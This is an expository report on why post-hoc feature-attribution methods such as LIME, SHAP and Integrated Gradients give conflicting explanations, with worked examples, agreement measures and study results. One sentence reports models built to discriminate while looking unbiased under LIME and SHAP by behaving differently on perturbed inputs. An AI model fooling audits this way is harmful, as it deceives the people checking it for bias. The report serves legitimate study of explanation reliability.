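# Conflicting post-hoc explanations of AI predictions and the case for standard measures of their reliability

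## What post-hoc explanations are and when two of them conflict

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. One of the most common kinds is feature attribution, which gives each input feature (an applicant's income, a word in an email, a pixel in a scan) a number for its contribution to one prediction. Two methods can give conflicting attributions for the same prediction of the same model, which Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. A data scientist they interviewed recalled a model that had denied a loan. One explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution to the denial, while another gave it a negative contribution, as though the bankruptcy had counted in the applicant's favour.

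### Why people explain models afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. If a lender's model adds up five weighted facts about an applicant, anyone can read the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees needs a second, simpler model to approximate it. Lenders and hospitals may still choose complex models because they often predict more accurately. Sometimes the people who want an explanation also have no access to the model's inner workings.

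A classifier can also be accurate for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined one that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training, but their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

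A local explanation covers a single case, such as one post or one loan application, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole population of inputs. Both can be correct even when they differ, since a feature that matters a lot overall may not matter for a particular person, and vice versa. For example, bankruptcy could rank low across all of a lender's applicants because most have never been bankrupt, yet still decide the few cases where it occurs. The explanations of the disputed loan are local, as are all the methods below except permutation importance.

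### What the main methods take in and return

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs only the ability to run the model. It first represents the input as parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a message or patches of an image. It then switches off random subsets of them, runs the model on each altered copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on the number of features, and the coefficients are the attribution. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts flu, and LIME returns "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

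SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Start from the model's average output, with no feature known. Reveal the features one at a time and record how far the output moves at each step. The movement usually depends on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average over all possible orders:

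$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $d$ features and $S$ is any group that leaves out feature $i$. The value function $v$ gives a model output when only some features are known. The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting output. An exact calculation covers $2^d$ groups. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore samples groups and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, but takes its weights from the Shapley formula.

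The next methods use derivatives, so they require a differentiable model, typically a neural network. The simplest, the vanilla gradient, takes one input and returns, for each feature, the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed slightly. It can miss a feature's importance where the output has levelled off. For example, if a model's output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that, the gradient at a feature value of 2 is zero, even though only that feature could have raised the output.

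Gradient\*Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear model, this is the weight times the value. The multiplication also gives any feature with a value of 0 a score of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a picture of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the map never highlights the ball, however much the classifier depends on it.

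Integrated Gradients deals with the levelling-off problem by collecting gradients along a route. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of features (a black image, for instance), and the method follows the straight line from there to the actual input $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution to feature $i$ of a model $F$ as

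$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with $\alpha$ running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

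Smilkov and colleagues found that an image classifier's gradients can change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes noisy copies of the image, computes the gradient for each, and averages the resulting maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well in their examples, and the averaged maps changed little beyond 50 copies.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition over the past decade. Their layers produce grids called feature maps, which record where in the picture certain patterns occur. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) describe the method in *Grad-CAM*. It computes the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each map in the last convolutional layer, then averages each gradient over the grid to get one weight per map. It adds up the maps using these weights to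 produce a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in two networks the paper mentions, that shows regions rather than individual pixels. It also sets negative totals to zero, so the heat map cannot show evidence against the class.

Permutation importance is the global method in this group. It scrambles one feature across the records of a dataset with known outcomes and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express this as the ratio of the model's error with the feature scrambled to its error without scrambling. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature for its accuracy. This score cannot settle the argument about the bankruptcy, because it measures accuracy over many people and does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the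 prediction for any one of them.

### The missing ground truth

A lender can eventually check a prediction, because the borrower repays or defaults, but no later event shows how much the bankruptcy contributed to the model's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two possible standards for a correct answer: the features that drive the outcome in the world, and the features that influence the model, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. An attribution has to meet the second standard. A lender who knows from experience that bankruptcies predict default knows something about borrowers that may not hold for the model.

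Removing a feature and seeing how the prediction changes may not show whether an explanation is correct. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the experimenter has to put something in its place, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for an empirical test of their own attribution method. None of the tests they could think of could distinguish between errors caused by the unnatural data, the model and the attribution method. Comparing heat maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects did not help either. In one picture of a butterfly on a leaf, the attribution also highlighted pixels on the leaf. That could be a mistake by the method, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies.

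Researchers can avoid some of this by building the data themselves, though they can't do so with a lender's real loan records. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground truth on real-world datasets "fundamentally ill-defined". It instead pastes six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that the background gives no clue to the class. Models trained on these pictures reach about 99% accuracy, from which the paper infers that they look at the shapes. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because a network might tell triangles from circles by their corners alone, and a map of the entire triangle would then overstate what the network uses.

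### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Without a known correct explanation to compare against, people judge explanations by other properties, which they often confuse with one another. Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input, the data or the model changes slightly. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what a human expert expects. This report uses "reliability" to cover all the properties that make an explanation safe to act on.

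An explanation can have one of these properties and lack the others. The newsgroup explanation that listed "Posting" and "Host" was implausible, and its implausibility was useful because it exposed what the classifier was doing. A method that named income as the top factor for every applicant would be perfectly stable whatever the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to produce a rationale for each decision. Unlike the newsgroup explanation, its rationales will tend to sound convincing, but they may have no connection with how the model decided. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where explanations carry legal consequences.

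People easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged their maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, which tests whether the maps match what a viewer expects to see. The data scientist with the two loan explanations did something similar, remarking that the prediction could be trusted under the explanation in which bankruptcy pushed towards denial but not under the other. That is a sensible judgement about the model if the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show which explanation is faithful. The model may have learned to treat bankruptcy as a point in an applicant's favour, in which case the lender most needed to see the odd-looking explanation.

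### Three situations that look alike

Practitioners say two explanations conflict when they differ on which features matter most, the order of their importance, or the direction of their effects. Differences in magnitude matter less, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. Conflicts arise in three situations, which call for different responses.

In the loan example, two methods explain one model. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of this that is small enough to work through by hand. The model's output is the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the case to be explained, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline, where the first input is always the smaller, so it gives that input the full credit of 1 and the second input none. The Shapley calculation raises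 the inputs one at a time. Whichever input is raised first changes nothing, because the other is still at 0, and whichever is raised second produces the whole rise. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets one half. Both calculations are correct, and both sets of numbers add up to 1. They differ because they rest on different assumptions about how to share credit, so more computing time would not make them agree. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

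Two runs of the same method on the same model and input can also conflict. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run fits its linear model to different data. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes that, and counts the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Shapley values estimated from random feature orders also vary, but predictably. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so four times as many orders halve the typical error. The vanilla gradient involves no random draws, so it gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is a misleading zero because the output has levelled off.

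In the remaining situation, one method is applied to two models that make the same prediction, and the explanations can differ while each is faithful to its own model. Such differences can be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM-based maps helped untrained people tell a stronger image network from a weaker one even when the two gave identical predictions. In medicine, the differences are less welcome. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models of comparable accuracy to identify people who had had a heart attack, using records of 1,500 people from the UK Biobank. They then ran LIME on all four models for the same person. Alcohol consumption pushed the prediction towards a heart attack in two of the models and away from it in the other two. The four models also gave this person different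 probabilities of a heart attack, so the explanations may differ partly because the predictions did, and not only because the models reached them in different ways.

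## How disagreement between explanations is measured, and how large it is

Counting conflicts between explanations requires a definition of conflict that a computer can apply. Krishna and colleagues based theirs on interviews with 25 data scientists, then used it to compare six explanation methods. The final version of their study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

### What data scientists count as a conflict

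The interviewees worked at three US companies in technology and financial services, and all used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two of the 25 (88%) said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into conflicting explanations. These figures probably overstate how common the experience is among data scientists in general, because Krishna and colleagues recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, and people who use only one method have no explanations to compare.

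The researchers also asked what makes two explanations disagree. Twenty-one interviewees considered the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically read the top 5 to 10. Nineteen cared about the direction of each feature's contribution, and 18 about the order of the top features. Sixteen checked the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan approval.

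Twenty-four of the 25 (96%) said that attribution values from different methods are not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore built their measures from the order and sign of the attributions alone. This avoids the problem of different scales but discards the attributions' magnitudes. If two features have attributions of 0.30 and 0.29, a tiny change can swap their order, and that swap counts as much as one between features at 0.30 and 0.01.

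### The six measures

Suppose a lender's model denies a loan, and two methods explain the denial by giving each feature a score. A positive score means the feature pushed the model towards denial. Features are ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Credit utilisation is the share of available credit that the applicant already uses.

| Feature | Explanation A | Explanation B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
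|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior default | +0.30 | −0.15 | 1 | 2 |
| Credit utilisation | +0.20 | +0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Income | −0.10 | −0.08 | 3 | 4 |
| Loan amount | +0.05 | +0.12 | 4 | 3 |
| Account age | −0.02 | +0.01 | 5 | 5 |

Four of the measures use only the top $k$ features of each explanation, where the user chooses $k$. Write $T_k(A)$ for the top $k$ features of explanation A, and $C$ for the features that are in the top $k$ of both. Feature agreement is the share of top features that the explanations have in common:

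$$\text{Feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}=\frac{|C|}{k}$$

With $k=3$, A's top features are prior default, utilisation and income, while B's are utilisation, prior default and loan amount. The two lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3.

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank $R$ in both explanations, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign $S$:

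$$\text{Rank agreement}=\frac{|\{f\in C: R_A(f)=R_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{Sign agreement}=\frac{|\{f\in C: S_A(f)=S_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

Prior default and utilisation have swapped places, so rank agreement is 0. Only utilisation keeps its sign, so sign agreement is 1/3. Signed rank agreement, the strictest of the six, requires both conditions at once:

$$\text{Signed rank agreement}=\frac{|\{f\in C: R_A(f)=R_B(f)\ \text{and}\ S_A(f)=S_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

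It is also 0 here.

The remaining two measures apply to any set of $n$ features that the user cares about, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When there are no ties it equals

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_f\bigl(R_A(f)-R_B(f)\bigr)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four of the five features in the loan example move by one place and account age stays put. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is $1-24/120=0.8$. Pairwise rank agreement takes every pair of features and gives the share that both explanations put in the same order:

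$$\text{Pairwise rank agreement}=\frac{\text{number of pairs in the same order in A and B}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

There are ten pairs. Only two change order, prior default with utilisation and income with loan amount, so this score is 0.8 as well.

Explanation A has the prior default as the main reason for the denial, whereas explanation B has it counting in the applicant's favour. Reporting only the rank correlation would suggest that the two explanations mostly agree. Both measures that score 0.8 are unaffected by sign when the ranking is by size.

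Rank correlation depends heavily on how the features are ranked. Krishna and colleagues define the top $k$ features by size, but their definition of rank correlation requires only that the ranks come from the explanation. Suppose the five features are ranked from the strongest push towards denial to the strongest push against it. Prior default then drops from first place in A to last in B, and the other four each move up one. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 0. Comparing correlations from two studies therefore requires knowing which ranking each one used.

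Rank agreement can also be too harsh. If B had the same order as A except that A's top feature had fallen to the bottom, every other feature would be one place off and the score would be 0. Krishna and colleagues tried a softer version, weighted rank agreement, that gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\text{Weighted rank agreement}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f\in C}\left(1-\frac{|R_A(f)-R_B(f)|}{k}\right)$$

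In the loan example, prior default and utilisation are each one place off and earn 2/3 of a point, so the score rises from 0 to 4/9. Rank-biased overlap, another option, gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses it to compare methods that trace a language model's output to documents in its training data. Both alternatives still ignore signs.

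### What agreement can and cannot establish

Before these interviews, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) had measured disagreement among LIME, Integrated Gradients, three related methods and explanations based on attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word influences the others in some language networks. The study tested two network designs on tasks involving single texts and pairs of texts. It used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of feature pairs that two explanations rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. (The loan example would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.) In most cases, none of the methods agreed.

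*Order in the Court* criticizes a particular use of rank correlation. Earlier researchers had compared attention weights with the output of another explanation method, then treated a high correlation as support for attention-based explanations and a low one as evidence against them. That only works if the other method is known to be right. The methods used for comparison did not agree with one another either, so the paper concludes that rank correlation is largely uninformative and does not measure the quality of an explanation.

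The scores can still detect conflicts despite this objection. If a default hurt the applicant according to one explanation and helped according to another, the two conflict whichever is right. But the objection is a reason not to infer correctness from agreement. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement across methods as a practical indicator of robustness. That is reasonable when the methods work in very different ways, but methods that share an assumption can agree because of it and all be wrong.

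### The experiment on tables of data

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, the vanilla gradient, Gradient\*Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used six kinds of model and four datasets, two of which are tables. The COMPAS table has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool used in US courts, had rated each defendant low or high risk. The German Credit table has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table the researchers trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), a neural network, and two models that combine many decision trees, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model.

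They tried to keep random noise out of the comparison by increasing the number of samples for sampling-based methods until further increases changed the explanations little. This took 2,000 samples for the tabular data. They called a disagreement non-trivial if the average score was below 0.75, or below 0.50 for rank correlation. By those cut-offs, the two explanations of the denied loan would pass on rank correlation and pairwise agreement and fail on the other four measures.

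Six methods make 15 pairs. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in closer to opposite orders than the same order. Almost every pair therefore conflicted seriously in some individual cases, even if its average correlation was not negative. Conflict in individual cases arguably matters more than the average to the person the prediction concerns.

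Average scores on COMPAS were somewhat higher for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, partly because chance alone produces higher scores on these two. The researchers used the top five of seven features, and any two sets of five drawn from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two explanations that ranked the features at random would average 5/7, or about 0.71, on feature agreement, just under the researchers' cut-off of 0.75. They would average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, but only 1/7 on rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. A score of 0.7 is therefore poor for feature agreement but quite good for rank agreement, and using the same cut-off for five measures hides this difference.

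Rank agreement, the share of the top $k$ places that hold the same feature in both explanations, fell as the researchers increased $k$, and so did signed rank agreement. The methods therefore matched more often at the top of the list than further down, which is mildly reassuring for someone who reads only the first feature or two.

Some pairs of methods agreed much more than others. The vanilla gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient\*Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, whichever measure or model the researchers used. Methods from different pairs consistently agreed less. This is unsurprising because Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients multiply by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline, and the other two do not. In a purely linear model with a baseline of zero, the two methods within each pair would give identical results, but a feature with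 a large weight and a value of zero would rank high under the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad and last under the other two.

### More features and more complex models

Disagreement on German Credit was similar to or stronger than on COMPAS, and rank agreement was lower for both the logistic regression and the neural network. Krishna and colleagues suggest that 20 features allow more possible orderings than seven, so two methods are less likely to produce the same one. The average rank agreement of random rankings drops from 1/7 to 1/20, which supports this explanation. The lower scores are therefore not good evidence that the methods explain the model with more features less well.

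A further test gave a similar result. The researchers added two larger tables, one of forest types and one, with 128 features, of gas concentrations. This time they used rank correlation and pairwise agreement, whose chance levels do not depend on the number of features. The overall level of disagreement did not change drastically from seven features to 128, although LIME and Kernel SHAP had a substantially lower rank correlation with the other methods on the 128-feature table.

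There is less evidence on whether model complexity increases disagreement. Explanations of the neural network disagreed at least as much as those of the logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate with simple ones, which gives explanation methods more ways to go wrong. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only two kinds of model. Gradient methods do not work on decision trees, so the researchers could compare only LIME with Kernel SHAP for the random forest and the boosted trees. The neural network was also the least accurate of the four models on both datasets, at 73% on COMPAS and 64% on German Credit. The experiment does not show whether explanations of a more accurate network would have conflicted less.

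### The experiment on text and images

For text, the researchers trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in sequence, to sort news items into four topics, which it did with about 91% accuracy. They treated each word as a feature and compared the 11 words that each explanation method ranked highest, around a quarter of the average item. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that the two methods put the same word in fewer than one in ten of the top places.

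This disagreement is severe, though a little less so than it sounds, because random rankings of 44 words would put the same word in the same place only about 2% of the time, and a one-place shift counts as a complete miss. Feature agreement, which ignores order, was higher for some pairs of methods. It reached 0.61 for the vanilla gradient and Gradient\*Input, against about 0.25 for random choices. On tabular data, these two methods were among the methods that consistently disagreed, so a finding about which methods agree on one kind of data may not carry over to another.

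LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other five methods on the news items, compared with 0.113 for Kernel SHAP. Four of the five methods in each average use gradients, so the difference mostly shows that LIME's rankings were closer to the gradient-based ones, not that its explanations were better. A different selection of methods could have reversed the result.

The image results range from near-perfect agreement to none. Using ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, Krishna and colleagues ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on regions of each picture, taken from existing outlines of the objects in it. The two methods agreed closely on every measure:

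| Measure | LIME and Kernel SHAP on image regions |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

On individual pixels, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other pairs of gradient methods showed similarly poor agreement.

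Krishna and colleagues infer that disagreement may depend heavily on whether the features are regions or pixels, and this is probably part of the explanation. A picture has far fewer outlined regions than pixels, and two methods that rank neighbouring pixels slightly differently may still pick out the same object. Rank correlation also gives the order of thousands of unimportant background pixels as much weight as the order of the important ones. But the experiment also used different methods for regions (LIME and Kernel SHAP) than for pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP are closely related, so they might have agreed well on other features too. Comparing the total gradient scores for each region would help to separate the effect of the features from the effect of the methods.

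The averages for the tables and the news items have standard errors of 0.01 or less. These errors reflect variation across test cases but not across trained models, because the experiment used only one model of each kind per dataset. The scores also don't indicate which explanation was right when explanations conflicted.

### Measurements on newer models

The LSTM and ResNet-18 are small by current standards. Researchers have since compared explanation methods on large language models and found similar results, though these comparisons are narrower.

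*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) examines whether the reasons a language model writes down match the words that influenced its answer. To check how much the result depends on the attribution method, it used both LIME and Integrated Gradients to rank the same sets of written explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The rankings agreed moderately overall, but the two methods ranked the same explanation first only about a fifth of the time. Models trained to give explanations more consistent with LIME did not become more consistent with Integrated Gradients, and vice versa. A developer who improves a model's explanations according to one method may therefore be fitting them to that method's assumptions.

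*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares explanations of a small classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The classifier's features are patterns of activity inside a language model, identified by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Across 116 of these features, two gradient-based methods correlated strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. The weights of a simpler linear classifier, which people might also read as a measure of importance, correlated with none of the three methods. The comparison ranked features by the size of their scores, so, like the 0.8 in the loan example, it could not show whether methods disagreed about the direction of a feature's effect.

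Explanations also conflict for tree-based models trained on tabular data, the usual form of data in lending. *XALIGN* compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the structure of decision trees, in case studies that included German Credit. For the same range of a feature's values, the three methods sometimes disagreed on the direction or size of the effect. *XALIGN* lists possible causes, such as regions with little data and interactions between features, and advises analysts to investigate those regions before acting on a prediction. The case studies illustrate the problem but do not estimate how common it is.

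### How much of the disagreement is noise

Practitioners usually run each method once, without the convergence checks that Krishna and colleagues made, so some of the disagreement they see will be random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this randomness in a study of how explanations of 120 cases change when a modeller sorts numerical features into bins, such as age bands. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between repeat runs on the same case, so comparing two single runs could not have shown whether binning had any effect.

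SHAP gave a clearer signal in the same study. With three bins, the typical change was about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. The top three features never moved, so here too, whether two explanations conflict depends partly on how far down the ranking one reads.

More samples do not remove every source of randomness. SHAP methods also need a set of background records to supply values for features they treat as unknown, and users often draw this set at random from the training data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) drew five sets of 100 background records for each of four datasets, two of them on credit, and compared the results. It found that disagreement from the explainer was greater on the larger datasets, while disagreement from the model was generally greater on the smaller ones. Checking for this can take days because it requires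 several runs, and a single run on 9,000 applicants from one of the credit datasets took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU.

### Whether every difference is a disagreement

Some researchers think the six measures count too much as disagreement. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only between methods that share a value function, a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, and a way of altering the data. The vanilla gradient and Kernel SHAP do not meet this condition because they compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. *GRANITE* (2026) uses a similarly restricted definition, under which two explanations disagree only if they describe the same kind of effect and differ because of how they fill in missing features or treat interactions between features.

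On these narrower definitions, many of the 15 pairs in Krishna and colleagues' experiment were not competing, and their low scores are not evidence of error. The practitioners' broader definition still covers a problem that the narrower ones leave out. A data scientist who sees two conflicting bar charts of feature importance for one denied loan has to decide which reasons to give, even if the charts measure different quantities. If they do, the data scientist first needs to decide which quantity to report. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same model output and use the same features, and then comparing their value functions.

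## Why methods disagree about a single model

Krishna and colleagues kept adding samples until the explanations barely changed, but the methods still conflicted, so most of the conflict must come from what the methods compute. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices that define an additive attribution, which splits a single number among the features. That number is usually the difference between the model's prediction and some starting output. Software often makes these five choices by default, so a user can compare two methods without knowing where their settings differ.

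### The five choices

The value function, which gives the model's output when only some features are known, needs a rule for filling in the rest. The marginal value function, also called interventional, fills the gaps with values from other people's records, whatever the known facts are. The conditional value function fills them only with values that occur alongside the known facts. If an applicant's rent is unknown and her income is high, the marginal version averages over everybody's rent and the conditional version over the rents of high earners. With $x_S$ for the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown ones, the two are

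$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The reference, or baseline, may be one input or a set of inputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate its effect with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both features are 0 in the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes one half to each. If the first feature is 1 in the baseline and the second is 0, it attributes 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline.

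The path from the baseline to the input determines how the total is split among the features, although the total itself depends only on the two endpoints. In the same model, again starting from zero, a straight path gives each feature half of the total. A path that raises the first feature to its final value before changing the second gives the second feature the whole total, because the product stays at 0 until the second feature changes.

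The perturbation distribution determines which altered copies of the input a method tries and how much weight each gets. If LIME used the Shapley weights and dropped its cap on the number of features, its regression would return Shapley values.

Some methods pass the prediction backwards through a neural network under a conservation rule, which keeps the total the same in every layer. The best-known, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output and divides each neuron's portion among the neurons that feed it. Under the simplest sharing rule, a neuron that received 3 from one source and 1 from another passes three quarters of its portion back to the first and one quarter to the second. Other sharing rules give more weight to positive contributions, so they can produce a different relevance map from the same network.

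### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The choice of value function can determine whether a feature gets any credit. Suppose a model takes two features and outputs the first, $f=x_1$. Each feature has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8, as it might be for standardized income and rent. Both features equal 1 in the case to be explained.

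The two value functions differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is not. The marginal version averages $x_1$ over everyone and gets 0. The conditional version averages it over people whose $x_2$ is 1, and with a correlation of 0.8 that average is 0.8.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

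The marginal Shapley values, averaged over the two possible orders, are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

and the conditional ones are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4$$

The marginal values show which inputs the model uses. The conditional values show how much an observer can learn about the model's output from each input, and rent is informative even about a score that depends only on income. The two sets of values are always equal when the inputs are independent.

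Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues preferred the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal version runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in real data. In the example above, it would pair an $x_1$ of 1 with an $x_2$ of −2, which almost nobody has. This is harmless when the model ignores $x_2$, but a complex model may behave unpredictably on such inputs. Sarpong and Commey cite Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminated on real records but appeared unbiased under LIME and SHAP, because the models behaved differently on the artificial records those methods generate.

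The same method name can refer to different calculations. TreeSHAP, for instance, can compute marginal SHAP values or approximate conditional ones, and the two give different results when features are correlated. Two analysts could therefore both report "the SHAP value" of rent for the same applicant and disagree on whether rent matters.

### Two correct answers with opposite signs

Methods can disagree about the sign of a feature's contribution even when the model has only one feature. For example, a model might score credit applicants with $f(x)=x-x^2/3$, where $x$ is the number of credit accounts in tens. The score rises from 0, peaks at 15 accounts, and then declines. An applicant with 20 accounts has $x=2$ and a score of $2-4/3=2/3$.

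The vanilla gradient is the slope at that point:

$$f'(x)=1-\frac{2x}{3},\qquad f'(2)=-\frac13$$

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(2)=(2-0)\int_0^1\Bigl(1-\frac{2\cdot 2\alpha}{3}\Bigr)d\alpha=2\Bigl(1-\frac23\Bigr)=+\frac23$$

The gradient and Integrated Gradients are both correct. The gradient shows that slightly more accounts would lower this applicant's score, and Integrated Gradients shows that having 20 accounts rather than none has raised it. Someone advising the applicant on what to do next needs the gradient, while someone explaining why the applicant scores higher than a person with no accounts needs Integrated Gradients.

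The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is a person with 10 accounts, Integrated Gradients gives 0, because 10 and 20 accounts produce the same score. If the baseline is a person with 15 accounts, it gives −1/12. Integrated Gradients can therefore give a positive, zero or negative attribution for the same model and applicant.

### Interactions between features

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. In the model that multiplies two features, neither has any effect while the other is 0, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. *GRANITE* distinguishes three ways. A pure effect is the change when a feature is added to an empty set, a full effect is the change when it is added to all the others, and a partial effect is the Shapley value, which averages the change over these two cases and all those in between. For the product model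 with a baseline of zero, each feature has a pure effect of 0, a partial effect of 1/2 and a full effect of 1. Only the partial effects add up to the actual change of 1.

Under *GRANITE*'s narrow definition, disagreement can come only from these categories and from the ways of filling in missing features. The two explanations must also have the same scope, so a local explanation and a global one never count as disagreeing.

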